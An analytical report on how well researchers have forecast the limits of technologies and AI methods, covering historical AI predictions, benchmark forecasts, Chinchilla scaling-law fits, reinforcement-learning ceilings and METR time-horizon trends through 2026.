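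Sood and colleagues chose their technologies without knowing how the forecasts would turn out, which makes their results more useful. In their sample, assuming a plateau for the next five years is a reasonable bet for a typical technology but a very bad one for a few that improve quickly. A median error mostly reflects how often forecasts are wrong, rather than by how much. Someone deciding whether to build an LED factory would have cared much more about the size of the errors.

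Their sample provides little evidence about the limits themselves. It records how well products performed but not how much was spent on research, so if a technology had been flat for its last five years, the data can't show whether it had reached its limit, lost its funding or only paused. They also tested formulas, whereas the IEA and the Atomic Energy Commission employed experts who knew a great deal about their subjects and still made wrong forecasts.

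Some of the flat stretches also result from how the researchers recorded performance. Sood and colleagues count an improvement only when a company starts selling a better product, and they assume that nothing improves in between, though a laboratory may be improving the technology every month. Their sample includes only technologies that reached the market, which leaves out those that stalled in the laboratory. Every test covered roughly the same five years, so the 25 results are not fully independent. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs cover more technologies and many more starting dates, but they also test formulas rather than experts' forecasts.

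## How well have AI researchers judged the reach of their own methods?

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have been predicting how far their methods would go. The best-known forecasts from the field's first decades predicted far too much progress, while several careful forecasts since 2021 have predicted much too little. Like the famous forecasts about other technologies, these cases can't show how often researchers misjudge a method, but they can help explain why they do.

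### Search, translation and expert systems

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had some reason for optimism. In 1956 Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. It searched for a chain of permitted steps that would prove each theorem, and used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to discard unpromising steps.

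The obstacle was combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible chains multiplies with every step. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 chains of five steps. A heuristic that discards seven of every ten options leaves only 243, few enough for a 1950s computer. But at 20 steps, the same heuristic leaves about 3.5 billion chains.

Simon and Newell knew about combinatorial explosion and had designed their heuristics to contain it. Claude Shannon had estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. But nobody knew how well heuristics would work on larger problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and named combinatorial explosion as a main reason for the field's disappointments. Britain then cut most of its funding for AI research.

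In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English. The researchers had chosen the sentences beforehand, and the program had six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that practical translation in important subjects might be three to five years away.

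In machine translation, the obstacle was ambiguity. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had been the field's first full-time researcher, illustrated it in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so they take the pen to be a playpen. A program would need this fact too, and Bar-Hillel saw no limit to the number of such facts that good translation requires. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising US government agencies, saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and most American funding for it stopped.

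Bar-Hillel was right about the limits of programs made of dictionaries and grammar rules, but he underestimated how much knowledge a machine could acquire. He dismissed supplying a machine with a universal encyclopedia as absurd, yet language models have since learned a good part of one from their training text. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". Today's models can correctly link "it" to the road in the first case and to the chicken in the second.

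In the 1980s many companies and governments invested in expert systems, programs that apply IF/THEN rules collected from human specialists. Mycin, an early expert system from Stanford, recommended treatments for infections. In a 1979 evaluation, outside experts rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own specialists.

Expert systems were hard to build because people had to write down all the knowledge by hand. According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, specialists and engineers could spend years or even decades on one system, and rules that made sense in isolation often had unexpected effects when combined with many others. This is easy to believe, since 100 rules form 4,950 pairs that might interact and 10,000 rules form about 50 million. Expert systems also lacked common sense. In 1984 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, pointed out that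 Mycin would prescribe two weeks of antibiotics for cholera, even though the patient would die before the treatment ended.

Edward Feigenbaum, the best-known advocate of expert systems, was calling knowledge acquisition a critical bottleneck by about 1980, before the boom had peaked. In all three cases, somebody had described the obstacle while most people were still optimistic. But the early problems were too small to show how quickly the obstacle would grow. A forecaster at the time would have learned more by asking how the programs performed on problems ten times as large than by asking whether researchers knew of any obstacles.

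### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel also identified the error behind many of these forecasts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus named it the first-step fallacy. It is the assumption that only more of the same work separates an early success from the final goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a common version, the belief that a program that does one narrow task well is a step towards general intelligence.

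Early successes are a poor guide to how much remains to be solved, because researchers tend to start with problems that their method can solve. Suppose a translation program gets 90% of unambiguous sentences right and 10% of ambiguous ones. It would score 90% in a demonstration that used only unambiguous sentences, but 26% on ordinary text if four fifths of the sentences there were ambiguous. Raising its score on unambiguous sentences to 95% would look like good progress in the next demonstration, but would add only one percentage point on ordinary text.

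Naam similarly criticises current AI benchmarks for favouring clear-cut tasks over the messier ones that people do at work, because a computer must be able to mark the answers right or wrong. He also finds that the length of the research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from problems that nobody chose for a test.

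Critics of this argument reply that some first steps did lie on a continuous path. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and 16 years later two pilots flew non-stop across the Atlantic. Chess is a good example from AI. In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus belittled chess programs in 1965 and lost a game to one in 1967. The prediction took forty years to come true, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, still worked mainly by searching through possible moves, about 200 million positions a second.

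Both sides can be right, because whether an early success is a first step depends on the goal. The chess programs of the 1950s were a step towards beating the world champion, but not a step towards doing any work a man can do. The fallacy is a mistake in an argument, so pointing it out does not show that the goal is far away or that the method will fail.

Forecasters can look at what a method needs to solve harder problems. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, played versions of a chess program against each other and found that searching one player's move deeper raised its rating by roughly 200 points. Computers were getting faster every year, so there was good reason to expect stronger programs without any new ideas. Expert systems, by contrast, needed more human labour for every new rule, and that labour was not getting cheaper.

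### Forecasts that were too low

Neural networks are the clearest case of a method that most of the field underestimated. *Perceptrons* discouraged work on them in 1969, and interest later revived but faded again in the 1990s. Most computer vision researchers instead used programs that looked for features people had chosen beforehand. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a medical scan that someone had to describe in terms such as "inflammation" before a program could learn from it.

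In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly competition to recognize objects in photographs. Their network made errors on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Researchers had used networks of the same basic type to read handwritten digits since 1989. Earlier networks had mainly lacked data and computing power, which the team got from 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards made for computer games. Researchers who tested neural networks on a few thousand pictures in 2005 could not see this advantage, because the networks often did no better than other methods on small data sets.

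In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and others published MATH, a benchmark of problems from American school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The researchers calculated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers) to solve 40%, and concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms. Steinhardt then paid professional forecasters to predict future scores. They expected over 50% by 2025, which surprised him because he had expected slower progress. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022.

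| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, competition programming | 14% | 33% |

Minerva had 540 billion parameters, and the trend required more than 10²³ times as many. Google had trained an existing language model further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and had it write out its working, which gave a score of 33.6%. The rest of the gain came from having the model solve each problem many times and taking its most common answer. The MATH paper was right that size alone would not be enough, but it did not foresee how little else was needed. Like the lithography experts who took k₁ to be 1, it extrapolated from methods that other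 people were about to change.

The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and forecasters about AI. When LiveCodeBench Pro appeared in June 2025, no model could solve any of its hard problems without outside tools. AI experts also did badly in a tournament the institute ran in 2022. As a group, they gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with good track records gave 2.3%. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*.

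Four benchmarks and one olympiad are a small sample, and the third row shows that forecasters sometimes expected too much. Developers also tend to work on the weaknesses a new benchmark reveals, which may help explain why low scores often rise so quickly. Forecasters might not underestimate progress in the same way on a problem that no company is trying to solve.

### The declared walls

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has probably warned of the limits of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) more often than anyone else. In January 2018 he suggested in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that the technique might be approaching a wall. He listed ten weaknesses, including its need for very large amounts of data, its trouble drawing conclusions that a text doesn't state outright, and answers that engineers could not fully trust. He wanted researchers to combine deep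 learning with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and facts of older AI. OpenAI released its first GPT model five months after the paper. Later GPT models became much better at drawing conclusions from text, but users still can't fully trust their answers.

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March, and many people have since cited the title as a mistake.

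In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus had by then defended the essay against Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He said he had never claimed to prove anything, but he considered the failures of very large models evidence that researchers should look seriously at alternatives. A study by 442 authors had just tested language models on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that larger models did better on some tasks but not others. Marcus wrote that "The stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'", though he did not doubt that language models had at least a little more room to improve. He put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90% and the chance that symbol manipulation would be part of the solution at 80%. Alexander's estimates were 60% and 34%.

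This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Marcus predicted that all progress would stop, but it is less convincing about how hard the wall was to get past. In October 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues collected 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. When they prompted an existing OpenAI model, Codex, to write out its reasoning before answering, it beat the average rater on 17 of them. Marcus was right that scale alone had not been enough, but on those 17 tasks the model needed only a different prompt.

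Whether the paradigm shift has happened depends on what counts as one. Marcus would have counted a system that combined a language model with other components, such as a separate memory for facts. Many of today's AI agents, which run programs and store notes, arguably fit that description, so he can claim to have foreseen them. He also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was simply a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Nobody will be able to run this test, because developers have long since changed much more than the size of their models.

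In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that several AI companies were disappointed with the results of larger pretraining runs, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had been a leading believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining had plateaued.

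OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its own tests largely confirmed the reports. GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for its predecessor GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, solved 87%. More pretraining still helped, but much less than training a model to reason. OpenAI had released the first reasoning models two months before the reports, and anyone who concluded from the reports that AI progress was ending had overlooked them. Even the narrower claim about pretraining may have been premature. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, its researcher Oriol Vinyals credited much of the gain to better pretraining and said there were no walls in sight, although Google benefits from that impression.

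Many users and journalists were disappointed by GPT-5 in August 2025, and some concluded that language models had stopped improving much. OpenAI had raised expectations very high. On the first day, the software that selects questions for longer reasoning malfunctioned, making the model seem worse than it was. GPT-5 was also only a modest improvement on OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier, and its answers still included made-up claims.

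GPT-5's time horizon was close to METR's trend, and people who compared it with GPT-4, released in 2023, saw a large gain. GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5. The following year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, a yearly survey of the field, had already concluded that spring that AI capability "is not plateauing".

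The warnings about reliability have held up better than the warnings about progress. R&D World, drawing on the same survey and other tests, reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for humans. When asked in February 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, 42 of 53 models said to walk, even though the car has to get there too. Such specific weaknesses can disappear quickly, and newer models may already have overcome these. Still, critics have pointed to errors of this type since at least 2018, and each generation of models has made new ones.

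### The ladder of generality

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a single account of both researchers' overestimates and their underestimates of their methods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality. At each higher rung, people need less effort to get a computer to do a new task, so they can use it for more tasks.

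Early machines had to be rebuilt or rewired for each new task, while programmable computers needed only a new program. With machine learning, programmers collected examples of the solution instead of working it out themselves. Deep learning removed most of the work of deciding what the computer should look for in those examples. Pretrained models need far fewer examples for each new task, and models trained to follow instructions often need only a request in plain language.

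Researchers at each stage of AI could see how much the latest method had added, but not how many more methods they would need. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, had programmable computers and hoped to make a significant advance in a single summer. Narayanan and Kapoor think people may be making the same mistake when they say that only one more ingredient is missing, such as more scale or the ability to learn from few examples, since several more may turn out to be needed.

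Viewing AI progress as a series of steps, each a new method, explains how researchers can be right that their method is a great advance but wrong that it will be enough to reach their goal. This view is of limited use for forecasting, because people can identify the steps only afterwards. Deep learning took off around 2012, pretrained language models around 2018 and instruction-following models around 2022, so the recent steps seem to be getting closer together. That might mean progress is speeding up, or only that we divide recent history more finely. This view also can't show how far the current methods will go before researchers need new ones.

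### What the AI100 panel says about scaling

Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel to assess the field. In the November 2026 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, a panel of 12 chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford tried to judge the reach of scaling, the practice of building AI systems with ever more data and computing power. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the report's 12 main conclusions. In the first, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI of the past five years, but adds that it "is running into data and compute constraints". The panel sees the frontier moving towards reasoning and inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer.

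Constantin (2026) adds in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel considers new, high-quality data scarce and the computing power for frontier models too expensive. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Both are shortages of the kind described in the first section, which more money or a better method might relieve. The panel's conclusion is therefore compatible with the AI Index, which measured what models can do rather than what it costs to improve them.

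The panel also lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields that people had believed to be beyond AI's reach, and says that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today. Smith reports that the panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the current pace continues, but the panel does not say whether it will.

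## Do neural scaling laws show where deep learning will level off?

The AI100 panel thinks scaling is running into shortages of data and computing power. Scaling laws estimate how much a neural network would gain if its developers could get more of both. They are fitted formulas that relate a network's prediction error to its size, training data or computation, and developers use them to plan expensive training runs. They are the closest thing to a forecast of deep learning's returns, and the best-known formula includes a limit. But that limit applies only to prediction error under one method of training, and researchers know it less precisely than the smooth curves suggest.

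### A formula that contains a limit

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They summarized the results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on each token is −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 nats when p is one half and 2.3 nats when p is one tenth. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the part due to limited training text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

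The irreducible loss, E, remains however large the model (N) and its training dataset (D) become. "She put the milk in the" could continue with "fridge" or "coffee", so no model can predict the next word with certainty.

Nobody has measured E directly. Researchers estimate it by extending the fitted curve to an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. Their estimate therefore includes both the true unpredictability of the text and any patterns that this type of network could not learn at any size. It also depends on which text they use and how they split it into tokens. In the terms of the first section, E is an asymptote for one technique on one measure.

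### Two fits to the same experiments

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their constants differ noticeably from the original ones:

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
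| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original constants, its limited size adds 0.085 nats to its loss and its limited data adds 0.142, so larger models and more text could still remove about 0.23 nats. (The rounded constants printed in the paper give 0.25.) With the refitted constants, the two terms are 0.081 and 0.075, so only about 0.16 nats could still be removed.

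The next table extends both formulas to larger models. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes about 100 times the computing power.

| Computing power, relative to Chinchilla | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

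Under the original formula, a model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's computing power would reach a loss of 1.81, which is below the refit's minimum of 1.82 for any model of this kind.

The refit is the better estimate, because the difference comes mostly from a mistake in the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants. Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed that the original paper's margins of error were implausibly narrow. They would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. But the refit's E still has a standard error of 0.03, so its 95% interval extends about 0.06 nats in each direction. That is more than a third of the 0.16 nats that Chinchilla had left to gain, and it assumes that the formula is right.

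### Good fits that disagree about larger models

Even without mistakes, the data may not determine the constants well enough for a long-range forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the usual fitting method to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. The method starts from thousands of guesses for the constants, improves each step by step, and keeps the best. Mlodozeniec and Frei then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well, and compared their predictions for up to 300 times the most computing power used in the data.

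Depending on the dataset, the most pessimistic of these fits gave an estimate of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that was 14 to 146 times as high as the most optimistic one. If a developer's computing power tripled every year, the predicted dates for reaching that loss would be 2.4 to 4.5 years apart.

Better fitting would remove some of this disagreement. By the usual method's own measure of error, the constants it found were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei could not determine how much disagreement would remain among nearly perfect fits to the real datasets, because that would have taken too much computation. They could do so for a simpler, artificial dataset, where two fits within 1% of the best still gave estimates of the required computing power that differed by a factor of 75.

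The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with one that raises the sum of the two shrinking terms to a further power, which makes the benefit of more text depend on the size of the model. On one large set of runs, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation in the data used for fitting, but the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large as the other's when predicting larger models. On the most distant predictions, the two did about equally well. As with the S-curves in the second section, a close fit to past data doesn't show which formula is right.

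### Confidence or diminishing returns

Scaling laws give many people confidence, and some of that confidence is justified. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from smaller models that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, and that existing models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla was a quarter the size of an earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on four times as much text with the same computing power. It did better on a wide range of tasks, and its MMLU score was the one that professional forecasters had underestimated. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its advice on dividing computing power between model size and training text held up. One of the four datasets that Mlodozeniec and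 Frei studied comes from a project that reports extrapolating successfully to 300 times the fitted range.

These successes concern how to divide a budget, or how loss falls along a particular series of models. A forecaster can get both right with a poor estimate of E, because E is the same however the budget is divided and matters most when the other terms are close to zero.

Others see the same formula as a warning because it implies diminishing returns. With the refitted constants, halving Chinchilla's reducible loss would take seven times the parameters and seven times the text, or 49 times the computing power. Halving it again would take another increase of about 49 times. As with computer chips, steady improvement therefore takes ever more effort. A later section discusses how long developers can keep increasing their spending.

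The warning is correct about cost, but it doesn't show that a plateau is near. Unlike an S-curve, this formula has no inflection point. Returns to computing power have been falling since the smallest model on the curve, even as language models became far more capable. Someone who cited falling returns in 2022 as evidence of an approaching plateau would have described the formula correctly but been wrong about what models would soon be able to do.

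### From loss to ability

Few people care about loss for its own sake, and a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the decisive step in a calculation, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.5. This lowers its average loss by only 0.0025 nats. Chinchilla's loss could still have fallen by 0.16 nats, enough for more than 60 such improvements.

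Gradual progress on single steps can also produce sudden progress on long tasks. If a task requires 100 correct steps and the steps are independent, a model that gets 95% of steps right completes the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. So loss could be close to its limit while some abilities are still improving quickly. A model can also get better at predicting text without getting better at anything its users want.

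Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often performance on practical tasks changes predictably with loss. They used results on 46 tasks from experiments by Samir Gadre and others, who had found that performance often follows a straight line when plotted against a simple mathematical transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted such a line closely. On the others, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

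Small changes in an experiment could alter the relationship between loss and test performance. As loss fell, performance on a test of common-sense questions went up and down in Gadre's experiments but improved smoothly in another team's. When Lourie and colleagues used a reading test to compare two collections of training text, which collection looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

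The 39% figure is only a rough guide to today's largest models. Lourie and colleagues reused the results of two projects, and the models in one of them had at most a billion parameters. Models that small often do little better than guessing, so some tasks may show no trend because every model in the sample was too weak. This seems to have happened with a set of yes-or-no questions, where a trend appeared once the models covered a wider range of loss. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods might make more tasks predictable.

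### Bends that give no warning

Some of the irregular tasks might follow a more flexible formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that allows the rate of improvement to change at certain points, which they call breaks. With a single break, and with E again standing for the limit, it is:

error = E + (b / x^c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−gf)

Here x is whatever developers increase, such as computing power. Well before the break at x = d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the error above E falls as x^−c. Beyond the break, it falls as x^−(c + g), so a positive g makes progress faster and a negative g slower. The constant f sets how gradual the change is.

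How much warning a forecaster gets depends on how sharp the break is. Suppose c is 0.3 and g is −0.3, so that progress stops completely after the break. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, the error at half of d is only 0.003% higher than it would have been without a break, a difference too small for any realistic measurement to detect. At ten times d, the error above E is twice as high as the earlier trend implied. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, the error at half of d is already about 13% higher, which careful measurements might reveal.

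This is the scaling-law version of the late damping described in the second section. A forecaster's estimate of E from the early points would also be misleading, because performance levels off far above it. Lourie and colleagues cite this work and conclude that nobody can extrapolate from small models to large ones across such a break.

The formula still does well when the data contain some sign of a break. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler formulas by fitting each to results at smaller scales and using it to predict results at larger scales. Theirs was the most accurate on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best formula came first on 14% and 10%. They acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula could fit almost any smooth curve, so the tests of extrapolation matter more than how well it fits. These tests mostly used data from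 around a single break, so they don't show that anyone could foresee a break that has left no trace in the data yet.

### What the formula holds fixed

A scaling law describes what happens when developers enlarge a model without changing anything else about how they train or use it, but in practice they change a great deal. For example, the 2024 reports of disappointing pretraining runs appeared just as reasoning models were providing another way to raise scores, and the Chinchilla formula has no term for this kind of improvement.

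The scaling law also has no term for the computation a model uses while answering. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter language model a set of planning puzzles. It solved 3.8% of them on the first attempt, but 34.0% when it had 1,024 attempts at each. The model's loss was the same in both cases. In practice, extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct answer, such as running tests on a computer program.

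New algorithms can change the constants in the formula, and small experiments sometimes understate how much they help. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts for each token, might save just 10% of the computing power in a small training run but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Someone who tested the idea only on small models would see almost no reason to expect a better curve.

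Scale-dependent algorithms also make measured progress in algorithms depend on growth in computing power, though forecasters often treat the two as separate. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company triples its computing power in a year and also improves its algorithms. Its new model is as good as one that would have needed ten times the original computing power with the old algorithms, so the new algorithms seem to have made training 3.3 times as efficient. At the original computing power, however, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. If computing budgets stopped growing, measured progress in algorithms would therefore slow too.

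Davidson is mainly interested in whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software while hardware stays the same. He guesses that this effect is small for that question, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, before computing power has grown much. It could matter more for a ten-year forecast. He asks companies to publish the figures that would show how large the effect is.

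### Does reinforcement learning have a ceiling?

Reinforcement learning now has scaling laws of its own, and some of them include an explicit ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They trained models on mathematics problems and regularly tested them on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They then fitted this curve:

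R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^s)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting level and M is the ceiling. H is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steeply it improves. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of computing power in place of time, so the ceiling is just as hard to estimate from early data.

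In their longest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the model leveled off near 0.65. When they fitted a power law, the type of formula used for pretraining, the ceiling was 1.0, or 0.74 if they left out some of the earliest data. Three runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

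This is one of the few times in AI that someone has forecast a plateau from a fitted curve and then observed it. But the forecast covered only a doubling of computing power. The fitting procedure also helped, because Khatri and colleagues searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80 and halfway points below 40,000 GPU-hours, so the fit could not have shown that most of the model's progress was still ahead.

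The ceiling depends on the model and how it is trained. In an early version of the method, doing the calculations in the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, instead of 14,000, slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Training on larger batches of problems had a similar effect. In both cases, the option that looked better at first ended up worse. Many other changes affected only how quickly the model reached its ceiling, and once the researchers had combined their best choices, undoing any one of them usually made little difference to the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the computing power.

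Other researchers describe the gains with a formula with no ceiling, in which every doubling of computing power adds the same number of percentage points to the score. Meta has reported such gains for its model Muse Spark. The formula must fail by the time scores reach 100%, but it could hold for a long time.

Cheng and colleagues fitted two formulas, one with a ceiling and one without, to two training runs that started from the same model. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. Both formulas matched the first 200 training steps almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable from each other. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much computing power. The run with only mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the run with added programming problems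 levelled off, a difference that the fits at step 200 had not shown.

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, its ceiling depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and developers would need better pretraining to raise it. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in mathematics, where models usually solved more problems on the first attempt after reinforcement learning but fewer within 1,024 attempts. But on the planning puzzles, the mathematics-trained version of the same 14-billion-parameter model improved on both measures, to 9.9% on the first attempt and 51.0% within 1,024. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of its answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that the original model could never have found those approaches.

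## Do current measurements show AI progress levelling off?

AI progress on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong had not levelled off by November 2026. Results on judgement and everyday research work look weaker, but researchers have not tracked them for long. A forecast from the start of 2026 shows how easily such measurements can suggest a limit that doesn't exist.

### A limit of about five hours

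In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged METR's finding that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR had also tried an S-curve and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that the inflection point had passed on 6 June 2025.

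The other figures reported for the curve give an upper bound on its limit, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out in August, two months after the inflection point, with a time horizon of 137 minutes, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. The average squared error over the 15 models was 27.37 square minutes, so the curve is within about 20 minutes (the square root of 15 × 27.37) of each model's time horizon. Its value was therefore at most about 157 minutes in August, and lower in June. Doubling 157 minutes puts the limit below about 5 hours 15 minutes.

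Later models soon passed it, but METR had by then enlarged its task set from about 170 to 228 tasks. Timothy Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that GPT-5's time horizon on the larger set is about three hours. The table raises the implied limit in proportion to the increase in GPT-5's estimate.

| Result | Task set | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Original | 2 h 17 min |
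| Implied limit | Original | below 5 h 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Original | 4 h 49 min |
| GPT-5, on the new tasks | Larger | about 3 h |
| Implied limit, adjusted | Larger | below about 7 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Larger | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Larger | about 16 h |

Opus 4.6 alone would not have shown whether progress was levelling off, since METR's confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. But Mythos Preview had a longer time horizon, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week on METR's revised tasks of November 2026. Astral Codex Ten puts the Ge forecast first in its list of people who called a plateau too early. There was already reason to doubt the forecast when the preprint appeared on 9 February, because its data stop five days before the release of Opus 4.5 and so leave out the figure METR had published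 for that model in January.

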